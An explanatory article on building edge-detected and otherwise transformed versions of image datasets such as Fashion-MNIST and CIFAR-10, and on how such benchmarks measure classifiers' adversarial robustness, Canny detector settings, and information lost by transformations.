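# Testing adversarial robustness with transformed versions of standard image datasets

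## What is a derived image benchmark, and what is it meant to test?

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures, and researchers compare them on a few standard public collections. A derived image benchmark is a test made by applying a stated transformation to every picture in one of these collections, called the source dataset, and keeping the labels. The transformation may blur the pictures, change their contrast, or replace each one with an edge map, an image that marks only the places where brightness changes sharply. The maker of the benchmark assumes that the original labels are still correct after the transformation, for example that a sandal still counts as a sandal after edge detection, so nobody has to label the pictures again.

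Researchers use such benchmarks mainly to study robustness, a classifier's ability to keep giving right answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter. One kind is robustness to deliberate attack. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Whether a score on transformed pictures is evidence of resistance to such changes depends a good deal on who transforms the pictures, which pictures they transform, and when they do it.

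### The source datasets

Four image datasets recur in this work, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. MNIST, which dates from 1998, consists of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST consists of product photographs from the online shop Zalando. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced it in *Fashion-MNIST* as a harder task, because classifiers had already passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST. They gave it the same format as MNIST, so a programmer can switch datasets by changing only the address the data come from. In their comparison, a support vector classifier, an older method that is not a neural network, reached 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings.

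CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and Krizhevsky, one of its three creators, distributes it from his home page. ImageNet is far larger, and its full version had more than 14 million images in 2014. In robustness research, though, the name usually means the 1,000-category subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). These photographs vary in size, and researchers rescale them before training; *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives the rescaled size as 256 × 256 pixels.

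| Source dataset | Content | Size in pixels | Numbers per image | Classes | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| ImageNet (challenge subset) | Photographs of many kinds, colour | 256 × 256 after rescaling | 196,608 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 / 100,000, with 50,000 more for validation |

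### Attacks, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to make a machine learning system give a wrong output. Using this definition for measurement requires a threat model that sets out what the adversary may do, since someone who can repaint the whole picture can defeat any classifier. The threat model specifies the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge (in the "white-box" case, every parameter of the network), and capabilities (how far the picture may change).

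For images, the usual limit is on the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The maximum allowed is called the perturbation budget, ε. Networks usually receive pixel values divided by 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 250 could rise only to 255, the maximum. These changes would not hinder a human viewer. But the limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in the direction that most harms the network's prediction.

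Now let h be the classifier, x a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, define the robust error as

RR(h) = E [ max L(y, h(x + δ)) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and E is the average over pictures and their labels. If L is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a picture counts as an error as soon as a single permitted change fools the classifier. Robust accuracy is then 1 − RR(h). With ε = 0 the attacker can do nothing, the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate, and one minus that rate is the clean accuracy.

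The trouble is the maximum, which is usually intractable to compute exactly. Experimenters therefore run an actual attack A on each of N test pictures and count the survivors, which Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write as

Acc(h, A) = (1/N) × (number of test pictures xᵢ for which h(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ).

A weak attack misses changes that would have fooled the classifier, so any resulting error in the count makes the classifier look more robust than it is. This matters for nearly every figure in the field.

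The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, that is, the direction in which each pixel value must move to make the answer worse. Every value then moves by a small fixed step α in that direction. Any value that has left the permitted range goes back to the edge of it (the "projection", Π), and the cycle repeats:

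xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L) ).

Four steps of 2/255 can raise the red value from 120 to 128. A fifth would raise it to 130, and the projection would then return it to 128.

A network's measured accuracy depends on how much effort goes into the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one of their networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under a one-step attack, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. Robust accuracy in practice therefore means accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget, and a figure without its ε and attack means very little. Dong and colleagues found that even the ranking of two defences can change with the budget or the number of steps.

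The same formula gives a method of defence called adversarial training, which looks for the network parameters that minimise the robust error. This places an inner maximisation (the attack) inside an outer minimisation (the training). For each batch of training images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the attacked images. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST after ordinary training and 98.8% after adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 the figure fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

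### Three experiments with the same edge maps

Robustness experiments can use edge maps at different points, and the resulting scores are easy to confuse because "accuracy on edges" could describe all of them.

Some researchers train a network on ordinary images and then test it on edge maps, without involving an attacker. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, did this as part of a suite of 15 corruptions of the MNIST test set. Their plain network classified 99.22% of the original digits correctly and 67.17% of the edge maps. They were measuring the response to distribution shift, a difference between training and test images. The edge maps were still readable, since the same network reached 99.11% on them after some further training on edge maps. Almost all of the 32-point loss therefore came from unfamiliarity, and Mu and Gilmer conclude that such a test loses its meaning once models train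 on its corruptions. They also note that their corruptions are the same for every model and do not seek the worst case.

The procedure is still in use. *RECAP* (2026), which proposes a new kind of classifier, tests models on corrupted copies of MNIST after training them only on the clean images. Its test set is also called MNIST-C, but it has five levels of severity and includes snow, frost and zoom blur, which Mu and Gilmer left out of their final 15 corruptions. Before comparing MNIST-C scores, readers should check which corruptions were used.

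A different experiment converts the whole dataset, including the training images, to edge maps, so the network never sees a photograph. Ding and colleagues converted datasets in this way using several transformations, including edge detection on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker alters the edge map itself, for instance by turning some of its black background dark grey, and the budget ε limits the change. The experiment estimates how robust a given training method can make a network on images with these pixel values. Training and test images come from the same source, so unfamiliarity with edge maps does not affect the result. The result does not directly apply to photographs, because an attacker who can alter only the photograph cannot directly change the edge map.

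Lastly, edge detection can be part of the system under attack. The attacker alters the original picture, the edge detector runs on the altered picture, and the classifier receives only the resulting edges. This tests whether edge detection removes the attack before it can affect the classifier.

The last two arrangements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) trained a network on MNIST edge maps without adversarial training, and it classified 96.4% of unattacked edge maps correctly. Borji then used 40-step PGD to attack either the edge maps or the digits before edge detection. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 92.3% with the edge maps attacked and 96.1% with the digits attacked. At 32/255, the figures were 34.5% and 95.5%, and at 64/255 they were 0% and 93.4%.

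The 93.4% may overstate the defence's robustness. Borji used the Canny edge detector, which makes a yes-or-no decision at each pixel and so lacks the useful gradient that PGD needs. PGD may therefore have missed harmful changes to the digits. Borji also tried attacks through differentiable substitutes for the detector, and the defence largely held, but how much this shows depends on how closely the substitutes match the detector. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence, including its preprocessing, and they regard evaluation against anything less as "of very limited utility".

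Unfamiliar images and adversarial ones also call for different remedies. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats robustness to rare and unusual events separately from robustness to adversaries, though it suggests that progress on one may help with the other. It also warns that research on adversarial robustness may focus too heavily on small changes bounded in an ℓp norm (such as ℓ∞), when a real attacker might just rotate the image.

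### Why researchers wanted other tests

The motive for transforming datasets came largely from a contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best clean accuracies on the two differed by less than three percentage points. Under attack, however, the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The gap is wider than it looks because the MNIST attacker had a perturbation budget more than nine times as large (0.3 is about 76/255).

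The clean accuracies may be less similar than they seem. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary networks got 0.8% of MNIST and 4.8% of CIFAR-10 wrong, a factor of six. Under attack, the error rates were 10.7% and 54.2%, a factor of about five. Measured by error rate, CIFAR-10 was already the harder dataset without an attack. It is still odd that the MNIST network did better under attack despite facing much larger changes to its images.

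These figures are historical. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) raised robust accuracy on MNIST to 96.34% at the same budget. For CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% as the best robust accuracy on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The model that achieved it has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.50% for the best model without adversarial training. The gap between the datasets has narrowed a great deal but has not closed.

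Part of the explanation is that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, with values close to 0 or 1. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding each value to the nearer of 0 and 1 restores the digit. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that this rounding alone made an ordinary network about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' model. According to Mu and Gilmer, that model had in effect learned to round pixels the same way, with a threshold around 0.5.

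A trick of this kind may not help against other attackers. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reported that robustness under ℓ∞ came with high susceptibility under ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the change, and ℓ0, which limits the number of altered pixels. Mądry and colleagues had found their MNIST network considerably resistant under ℓ2, but they tested it with PGD, a gradient attack, and a network that thresholds its input probably gives such an attack little gradient to follow. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes MNIST as typically a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, and traces its use to a proposal for a toy task.

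Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes the colour, resolution, subject matter, backgrounds and usually the network as well, so nobody can tell from the two scores which change lowered robust accuracy. A derived benchmark allows something closer to a controlled experiment. An edge-detected Fashion-MNIST keeps the garments, labels and image size of its source but removes the shading, so any change in robust accuracy has far fewer possible causes.

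A transformation may change a model's score for reasons other than robustness, such as destroying information that the task requires or leaving the attacker less room to alter the image. Ding and colleagues therefore advise anyone who introduces a new dataset for this purpose to ask whether it is "harder in the right way". This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. A derived robustness benchmark has construct validity to the extent that models score higher because they resist attack better, rather than because they are familiar with the transformation or the transformed pixel values happen to favour them.

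## How is an edge-detected version of a dataset made?

Ding and colleagues made their edge-detected Fashion-MNIST by running the Canny edge detector over the photographs. Mu and Gilmer used the same detector, as did Borji. Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, designed it to find the real edges and few false ones, mark each edge close to its true position, and mark it only once. Running it takes a line or two of code. But the detector has several settings, and libraries implement it differently, so two people who apply "Canny" to Fashion-MNIST can get noticeably different datasets.

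### The steps of the Canny detector

The detector works on a greyscale picture, where each pixel has a single brightness value. It first smooths the picture, because otherwise a single noisy pixel would look like an edge. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that decrease with distance along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The width of the curve, σ, sets how far the averaging reaches. OpenCV's *Canny Edge Detector*, a page from the manual of a popular image-processing library, gives a 5 × 5 grid of weights in which the central pixel has a weight of 15/159 and each corner pixel has a weight of 2/159.

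The detector then measures how fast the brightness changes at each pixel, usually with a pair of Sobel filters. The horizontal filter adds up the three pixels to the right of a point, counting the middle one double, and subtracts the same sum for the three on the left. The result is Gx. The vertical filter does the same with the pixels below and above, which gives Gy. The strength of the edge is the gradient magnitude,

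G = √(Gx² + Gy²),

and the angle of the gradient, with tan θ = Gy / Gx, gives the direction across the edge.

A contour in a smoothed picture produces high gradient magnitudes over a band several pixels wide. To thin the band, the detector compares each pixel's magnitude with those of its two neighbours in the gradient direction and sets it to zero if either neighbour has a higher one. This leaves a line about one pixel wide.

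Finally, the detector applies two thresholds. Any remaining pixel above the high threshold is an edge, and any pixel below the low threshold is not. A pixel between the two is an edge only if a chain of such pixels connects it to one above the high threshold. Canny introduced this rule, known as hysteresis, because a single threshold breaks a contour into dashes where the contour's strength fluctuates around that threshold. Canny set the high threshold at two to three times the low one. The output is a binary image with white edges on a black background.

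### A patch of pixels worked through

The patch below comes from a smoothed picture with a black background on the left and a garment on the right. The garment gets darker towards the bottom, and the same fade continues below the patch.

| Row | Pixel values after smoothing | Gradient magnitude, middle three columns | Canny output, middle three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 8, 40, 72, 80 | | |
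| 2 | 0, 7, 35, 63, 70 | 141, 228, 155 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 6, 30, 54, 60 | 121, 196, 137 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 5, 25, 45, 50 | 101, 165, 120 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 4, 20, 36, 40 | | |

For the pixel at the centre, whose value is 30:

Gx = (63 − 7) + 2 × (54 − 6) + (45 − 5) = 192

Gy = (5 + 2 × 25 + 45) − (7 + 2 × 35 + 63) = −40

G = √(192² + 40²) ≈ 196

The gradient lies about 12° from the horizontal, so the thinning step compares the centre pixel with its left and right neighbours, which have magnitudes of 121 and 137. The centre pixel is stronger than both, so the step keeps it and sets the two neighbours to zero. The same happens in the rows above and below.

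The sample code in OpenCV's *Canny Edge Detection* uses a low threshold of 100 and a high threshold of 200. With these values, only the top pixel of the line, at 228, passes the high threshold. The other two, at 196 and 165, lie between the thresholds, and the detector keeps them because they connect to the top pixel.

With a high threshold of 230, all three pixels are discarded unless the contour reaches 230 somewhere outside the patch. The formula for the magnitude can matter just as much. To save computation, OpenCV by default replaces the square root with the sum |Gx| + |Gy|, which raises the three magnitudes to 264, 232 and 200, so the contour is kept at the same threshold. A dataset's description must therefore include the software and its options as well as the thresholds.

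### Graded edges: Sobel filters and learned detectors

Stopping after the gradient step gives a Sobel edge map, like the magnitudes in the table. The map is graded, so a faint edge shows up as dark grey instead of disappearing, and there are no thresholds to choose. The magnitudes can exceed 1,000 for ordinary pixel values, so they have to be rescaled to fit the range from 0 to 255. Dividing every picture by the same number keeps faint pictures faint, while dividing each picture by its own maximum makes the strongest edge in every picture equally bright.

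Sobel and Canny maps also respond differently to small changes in the picture. Darkening a garment slightly makes its edges slightly darker in a Sobel map. The same change usually has no effect on a Canny map, but it can delete a whole stretch of contour if the stretch's only pixel above the high threshold falls below it.

Learned detectors replace the hand-written rules with a neural network trained on edges people have drawn. Xie and Tu introduced an influential one, HED, in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (2015). Grompone von Gioi and Randall describe how it works in *A Brief Analysis of the Holistically-Nested Edge Detector* (2022). A colour picture passes through five groups of layers, which work at full, half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth resolution. Each group produces its own edge map. HED enlarges the five maps to the original size and combines them in a weighted sum. It then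 converts each pixel's sum to a score between 0 and 1, which expresses confidence that the pixel belongs to an edge.

HED was trained on 28,800 images made by rotating, flipping and rescaling only 300 photographs. The people who annotated the photographs mostly left fine texture unmarked, and HED ignores it too. On a test pattern of converging stripes, Grompone von Gioi and Randall found that HED stopped detecting edges once the stripes narrowed to about 10 pixels. With photographs, ignoring texture can be an advantage over the Canny detector, which often fails to tell texture from edges, as Shu (2024) points out in *High-Precision Edge Detection via Task-Adaptive Texture Handling and Ideal-Prior Guidance*. However, HED's lines are usually about five pixels wide, nearly a fifth of the width of a Fashion-MNIST image.

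A learned detector also has settings, such as which stage to take the edge maps from. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) used RCF, a later network of this kind, whose early layers produce finer maps than its later ones. The study used maps from the second of four stages, which still kept the essential details of shape.

HED is also differentiable, so an attacker can calculate a gradient showing how a small change to any input pixel alters the edge scores. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (Cosgrove and Yuille, 2019) used this to make HED miss real edges and report false ones. Pixel changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 lowered a standard accuracy score for HED's edge maps from 0.775 to 0.312. Thinning or thresholding HED's output to get crisp lines removes this gradient, as with the Canny detector.

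### Smoothing and thresholds

Smoothing and thresholds together determine how strong an edge must be to be detected. The detector in the Python library scikit-image, *canny.py*, defaults to σ = 1 and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, for brightness between 0 and 1. One can calculate from the code that, with these settings, a long straight edge needs a brightness step of about 20 levels out of 255 to start a line and about 10 to continue one. If σ rises to 3 and the thresholds stay the same, the figures become 49 and 25, because wider smoothing flattens the step.

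Wider smoothing suppresses noise, but it also moves the edges. Canny showed that for a simple step in brightness, a filter four times as wide doubles the signal-to-noise ratio and halves the precision of the edge's position. The loss of precision matters most in small pictures. *Image edge enhancement for effective image classification* (2024) ran scikit-image's detector with σ = 3 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. With that σ and the default thresholds, a white line one pixel wide on a black background only just passes the high threshold, and the detector draws it as two lines six pixels apart.

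Thresholds can damage the images even more. Suppose a dataset contains a pair of trousers with a brightness of 15 on a black background, and a pale shirt with a pattern of small squares. The squares are four pixels wide and 18 levels darker than the cloth, and they don't touch each other or the shirt's outline. With the defaults of *canny.py*, the shirt becomes a clean outline, but the picture of the trousers turns black. Halving both thresholds brings back the trousers but covers the shirt in little squares. No fixed pair of thresholds gives a clean outline of both garments, because the squares differ from the cloth by 18 levels and the trousers differ from their background by only 15.

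One remedy is to set the thresholds separately for each picture. Canny did this in 1986 by estimating the noise in the picture. The *Canny* function in the image-processing library DIPlib sets the high threshold so that a chosen percentage of pixels have gradients above it, and *canny.py* has a similar option. At 10%, about 78 of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST picture exceed the threshold before thinning, and the trousers keep their outline. However, roughly the same number of pixels then exceed the threshold in every picture, so the detector may mark faint folds in a plain garment and miss real contours in a busy one.

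The studies of edge maps chose their settings differently. In their main text, Ding and colleagues specify σ = 1 but give no thresholds. Borji adjusted the settings for each dataset. Mu and Gilmer tuned the severity of their corruptions so that networks made more mistakes while the digits stayed recognisable, so their test is difficult partly because of this tuning.

Programmers can easily set the thresholds wrong, because their effect depends on how the picture is stored. *canny.py* divides any explicitly passed thresholds by the largest value that the picture's number format allows. For a picture stored as fractions between 0 and 1, the divisor is 1, so passing 0.1 and 0.2 reproduces the defaults. If the same picture is stored as whole numbers up to 255, those thresholds become 255 times smaller, and a difference of a single brightness level is enough to start an edge. The edge maps then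 fill with texture and noise.

### Colour, size and file format

Canny detectors generally need a greyscale image, so colour datasets are first converted to greyscale. Pure red and a medium green have almost the same brightness under the usual conversion, so a red fruit against leaves of that green would have no outline. HED takes colour input and could still separate them. Borji reports that computing edges from all the image channels improved results on some datasets, including a traffic-sign dataset, but worsened them on CIFAR-10.

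The loss of colour can affect scores even before edge detection. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) took a network trained on colour ImageNet pictures and tested it on greyscale copies. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. It would be useful to report such a network's greyscale accuracy alongside its accuracy on edge maps.

Many networks expect colour input, so programmers often copy the single-channel edge map into three identical channels, as in *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025). An attacker who alters the resulting map can then change each channel independently, unless the rules of the test forbid it.

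Resolution limits what edge maps can show. In a picture 28 pixels wide, a sandal strap may be only one or two pixels across, and the detector has to fit a line on each side of it. *canny.py* also discards the outermost ring of pixels because, according to a comment in the code, what lies beyond the edge of the image is unknown. The ring makes up about 14% of a Fashion-MNIST picture but less than 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide. Results on small pictures also may not carry over to large ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) found that robustness to corruptions at 32 × 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger images.

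Borji enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 before detecting edges, to give contours more room. A network trained on the edge maps still reached only 49.0% clean accuracy, compared with 88.7% for one trained on the images themselves. Enlarging an image adds no detail, and it changes the effect of the detector's thresholds, because a gradual change in brightness is spread over twice as many pixels and so becomes half as steep.

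Resizing an edge map after detection can leave it no longer binary. When software halves the map's size by averaging blocks of four pixels, a white line one pixel wide turns mid-grey. Rotating the map slightly, a common way of adding variety to training data, also creates greys, as does saving it as a JPEG, which approximates the picture in small blocks and leaves faint ripples around sharp lines. PNG files preserve every pixel value. These greys matter in a robustness benchmark because pixels close to pure black or white can make attacks easier to resist, as they do in MNIST.

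Finally, the maker has to decide whether to transform only the test images, as in MNIST-C, or the training images too, as Ding and colleagues did. Training on other altered images is a poor substitute for training on edge maps. When Mu and Gilmer trained their network further on the 30 other corruptions they had considered, its accuracy on edge maps rose only from 67.17% to 73.98%.

### Keeping the old labels

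Ding and colleagues apply a milder transformation, a slight smoothing of MNIST digits. They justify keeping the original labels on the grounds that each label is about as probable given the transformed image as given the original, or P(y | T(x)) ≈ P(y | x), where T is the transformation. It is hard to dispute that slightly smoothed digits meet this condition.

Edge detection is more likely to violate the condition, because different pictures can have the same edge map. Fashion-MNIST has separate classes for pullovers and coats. If a certain pullover and a certain coat differ visibly only by a zip, and the zip's contrast is too low to start an edge, their maps may be identical, and one of the two labels must then be wrong for its map. The dark trousers are a clearer case, because the benchmark would contain a black square labelled "trouser" and would count any other answer as an error.

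Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained and tested on their edge maps reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 92.7% on the original photographs. Most of the maps must therefore still carry enough information to identify the garment. But the average does not show which maps have lost that information, and a network may rely on patterns that no person would notice. Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that their altered digits were still readable. Garments are harder to tell apart, so showing the edge maps to people who have not seen the labels is a more convincing check.

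## What information does a transformation remove, and how can one check?

An ordinary network is 4.4 percentage points less accurate on the edge maps of Fashion-MNIST than on the photographs, even when it is trained on edge maps. Edge detection may have removed information about the garments, or it may have kept the information in a form that the network uses poorly. A robustness benchmark needs to distinguish these cases because, if the information is gone, no training method can recover the lost accuracy, and a low score under attack partly reflects the missing information.

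### What common transformations take away

| Transformation | Removes | Leaves | May add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Differences in colour between equally bright areas | Brightness, and with it most shape and texture | Nothing |
| Silhouette (the object in solid black on white) | Colour, shading, texture and contours inside the object | The outer contour | Errors in separating object from background |
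| Canny edge map | Colour, shading, the strength of each edge, and which side of it was brighter | The position of contours, and any texture strong enough to start an edge | Double lines around thin parts |
| Style transfer | Much of the original texture and colour | Large-scale shape | The texture and colour of another picture |
| Low-pass filter (blur) | Fine detail | Large areas and gradual shading | Nothing |
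| High-pass filter | Overall brightness and gradual shading | Fine detail and sharp edges | Halos beside strong edges |
| Patch shuffling | The arrangement of the patches | Everything inside each patch | Straight edges where patches meet |

Style transfer uses a trained network that detects where various small patterns occur in a picture. It keeps the layout of patterns from one picture and applies the pattern statistics of another, such as how often two patterns occur together. These statistics don't depend on position, so they capture texture well, but they also capture colour.

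A low-pass filter smooths a picture, as one step of the Canny detector does, and a high-pass filter subtracts the smoothed picture from the original. For example, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns the row 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 into about 10, 10, 37, 63, 90, 90. Subtracting this from the original row leaves 0, 0, −27, 27, 0, 0. The two results add up to the original, so together they keep all of its information.

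None of these operations isolates one visual property. Blurring a shirt enough to remove its weave also removes its buttons, which are part of its shape, and an edge map of a checked shirt still shows the checks, which are texture.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory puts a limit on what any transformation can preserve. Let Y be the label and X the picture. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the label. For any transformation T,

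I(Y;T(X)) ≤ I(Y;X).

Processing a picture cannot increase the information it contains about its label. This holds even if the transformation is random, as in patch shuffling, provided that it uses no information about the label beyond what the picture provides.

Suppose a dataset has four equally common pictures: a pullover, a coat, a pair of trousers and a sandal. Identifying one of four equally likely labels takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and each picture X determines its label Y, so I(Y;X) = 2 bits. Now suppose edge detection, T, turns the pullover and the coat into the same map. This shared map comes up half the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, while the other two maps leave none. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, and I(Y;T(X)) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. No classifier can exceed 75% accuracy on these maps, because on the shared map it can do no better than guess between two equally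 likely labels.

Mutual information is hard to use on a real dataset. It is difficult to estimate for data with hundreds of dimensions. If no two edge maps in a collection are identical, a lookup table can match every map to its correct garment label, so counting within the collection would suggest that no information has been lost. The measure also includes evidence that no practical classifier could extract. For instance, one can generally undo a Gaussian blur in exact arithmetic, and the fine detail is permanently lost only when software rounds the result to whole brightness levels.

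### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure only the information that a given set of models can extract. They use encrypted messages as an example. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about its subject as the plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to anyone else.

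The amount of usable information in an image depends on the model using it. For example, scrambling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information between images and labels unchanged. The scrambled images would still be much harder to classify for a convolutional network (CNN), the standard image classifier in these studies, because it relies on small patterns among neighbouring pixels. A fully connected network feeds every pixel into every unit of its first layer, regardless of which pixels are neighbours, so the scrambled images would be exactly as easy for it to classify as the originals.

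Let V be the family of permitted models, for example all networks with a certain layout, whatever their weights. Write f[x](y) for the probability that model f gives to label y after seeing picture x, and f[∅](y) for the probability it gives without any picture. Xu and colleagues define

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V can reach,

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach,

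I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The last line is the usable information, or V-information. If V contains every possible function, it equals the ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. Suppose each picture has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal chance, and the label states whether they differ. A logistic classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and turns the sum into a probability, can do no better than predict 50% for every picture, so it gets 0 bits of information about the label. Replacing each picture with the absolute difference between its pixels, a tiny edge detector, lets the same kind of classifier get the full bit. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violating the data-processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) denies any violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They disagree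 only about wording, since the inequality always holds for mutual information but need not hold for usable information.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) turned the definition into a measure of dataset difficulty. The experimenter trains one model with the inputs and another without them, then compares the probabilities they assign to the correct labels in held-out data. With ten equally common classes, the model without pictures assigns every label a probability of 0.1, so the correct label's negative log₂ probability is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If the model with pictures assigns the correct label 0.8, this value falls to 0.32 bits, so that picture supplied 3 bits. If the picture is instead the black square labelled "trouser" and the model assigns that label only 0.05, the value rises to 4.32 bits and the picture's contribution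 is −1 bit. The average contribution over all the test pictures is an estimate of the usable information.

The maker of a derived benchmark could use the scores of individual pictures to help find labels that no longer fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that several of the lowest-scoring examples in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had wrong labels.

One study measured the effect of transformations on text. In a hate-speech dataset, the full posts gave BERT, a language model, 0.724 bits of information about the label. After everything except 50 potentially offensive words was removed, 0.490 bits remained. The study suggests doing the same with image filters. However, the estimate becomes less reliable when a model is overconfident. In the study's experiments, long training reduced the measured information well before it made much difference to accuracy.

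### The retraining check

Image studies usually report accuracy instead of bits, and a simpler check is available to them. It needs three figures:

- A: accuracy on the original images after training on originals
- B: accuracy on transformed images after training on originals
- C: accuracy on transformed images after training on transformed images

When a model trained on original images loses accuracy on transformed ones, the drop can reflect both lost information and distribution shift. Training the model on transformed images helps separate the two. If its accuracy on them then matches its accuracy on the originals, the transformed images still hold enough information for the task, and the drop came from the mismatch between training and test images. For example, further training on Mu and Gilmer's edge-detected digits restored almost all the lost accuracy.

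Retraining on transformed images often recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion* (2024), Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues smoothed street scenes with a method that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, which removes surface texture and keeps outlines. They then trained networks to classify objects cut out of the scenes. Accuracy was 91.25% on the originals, 56.52% on smoothed images without retraining, and 81.60% with it. Retraining recovered about 25 of the 35 points lost. When each class counts equally, the unrecovered loss rises from 9.7 to 13.6 points, so the rarer classes lost more accuracy.

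Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used a much harsher transformation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They created Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. A ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 92.9% on ImageNet and 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. After training on stylised pictures, it scored 79.0% on them, recovering all but about 14 of the 76.5 lost points.

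The accuracy after retraining also gives a minimum for the information that remains. According to Fano's inequality, a standard result, a classifier with error rate e on ten equally common classes implies

I(Y;T(X)) ≥ log₂ 10 − h(e) − e · log₂ 9,

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Ding and colleagues' network made 11.7% errors on the edge maps of Fashion-MNIST, so those maps hold at least 2.43 of the possible 3.32 bits. The 7.3% error rate on photographs implies at least 2.71 bits. Since a better network could raise either minimum, the difference between them does not measure what edge detection removed.

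An accuracy gap that remains after retraining does not prove that the transformation removed information, because the network may be poorly suited to the transformed images. Borji's network for CIFAR-10 edge maps was about 40 percentage points less accurate than the one for full images, but this result does not show how much of the gap a network better suited to sparse lines would close. Full recovery of accuracy does not prove that all the information survived either, because images contain redundant evidence. A network trained on greyscale images may recognise a fire engine by its ladder and be as accurate as before, even though the transformation removed the colour.

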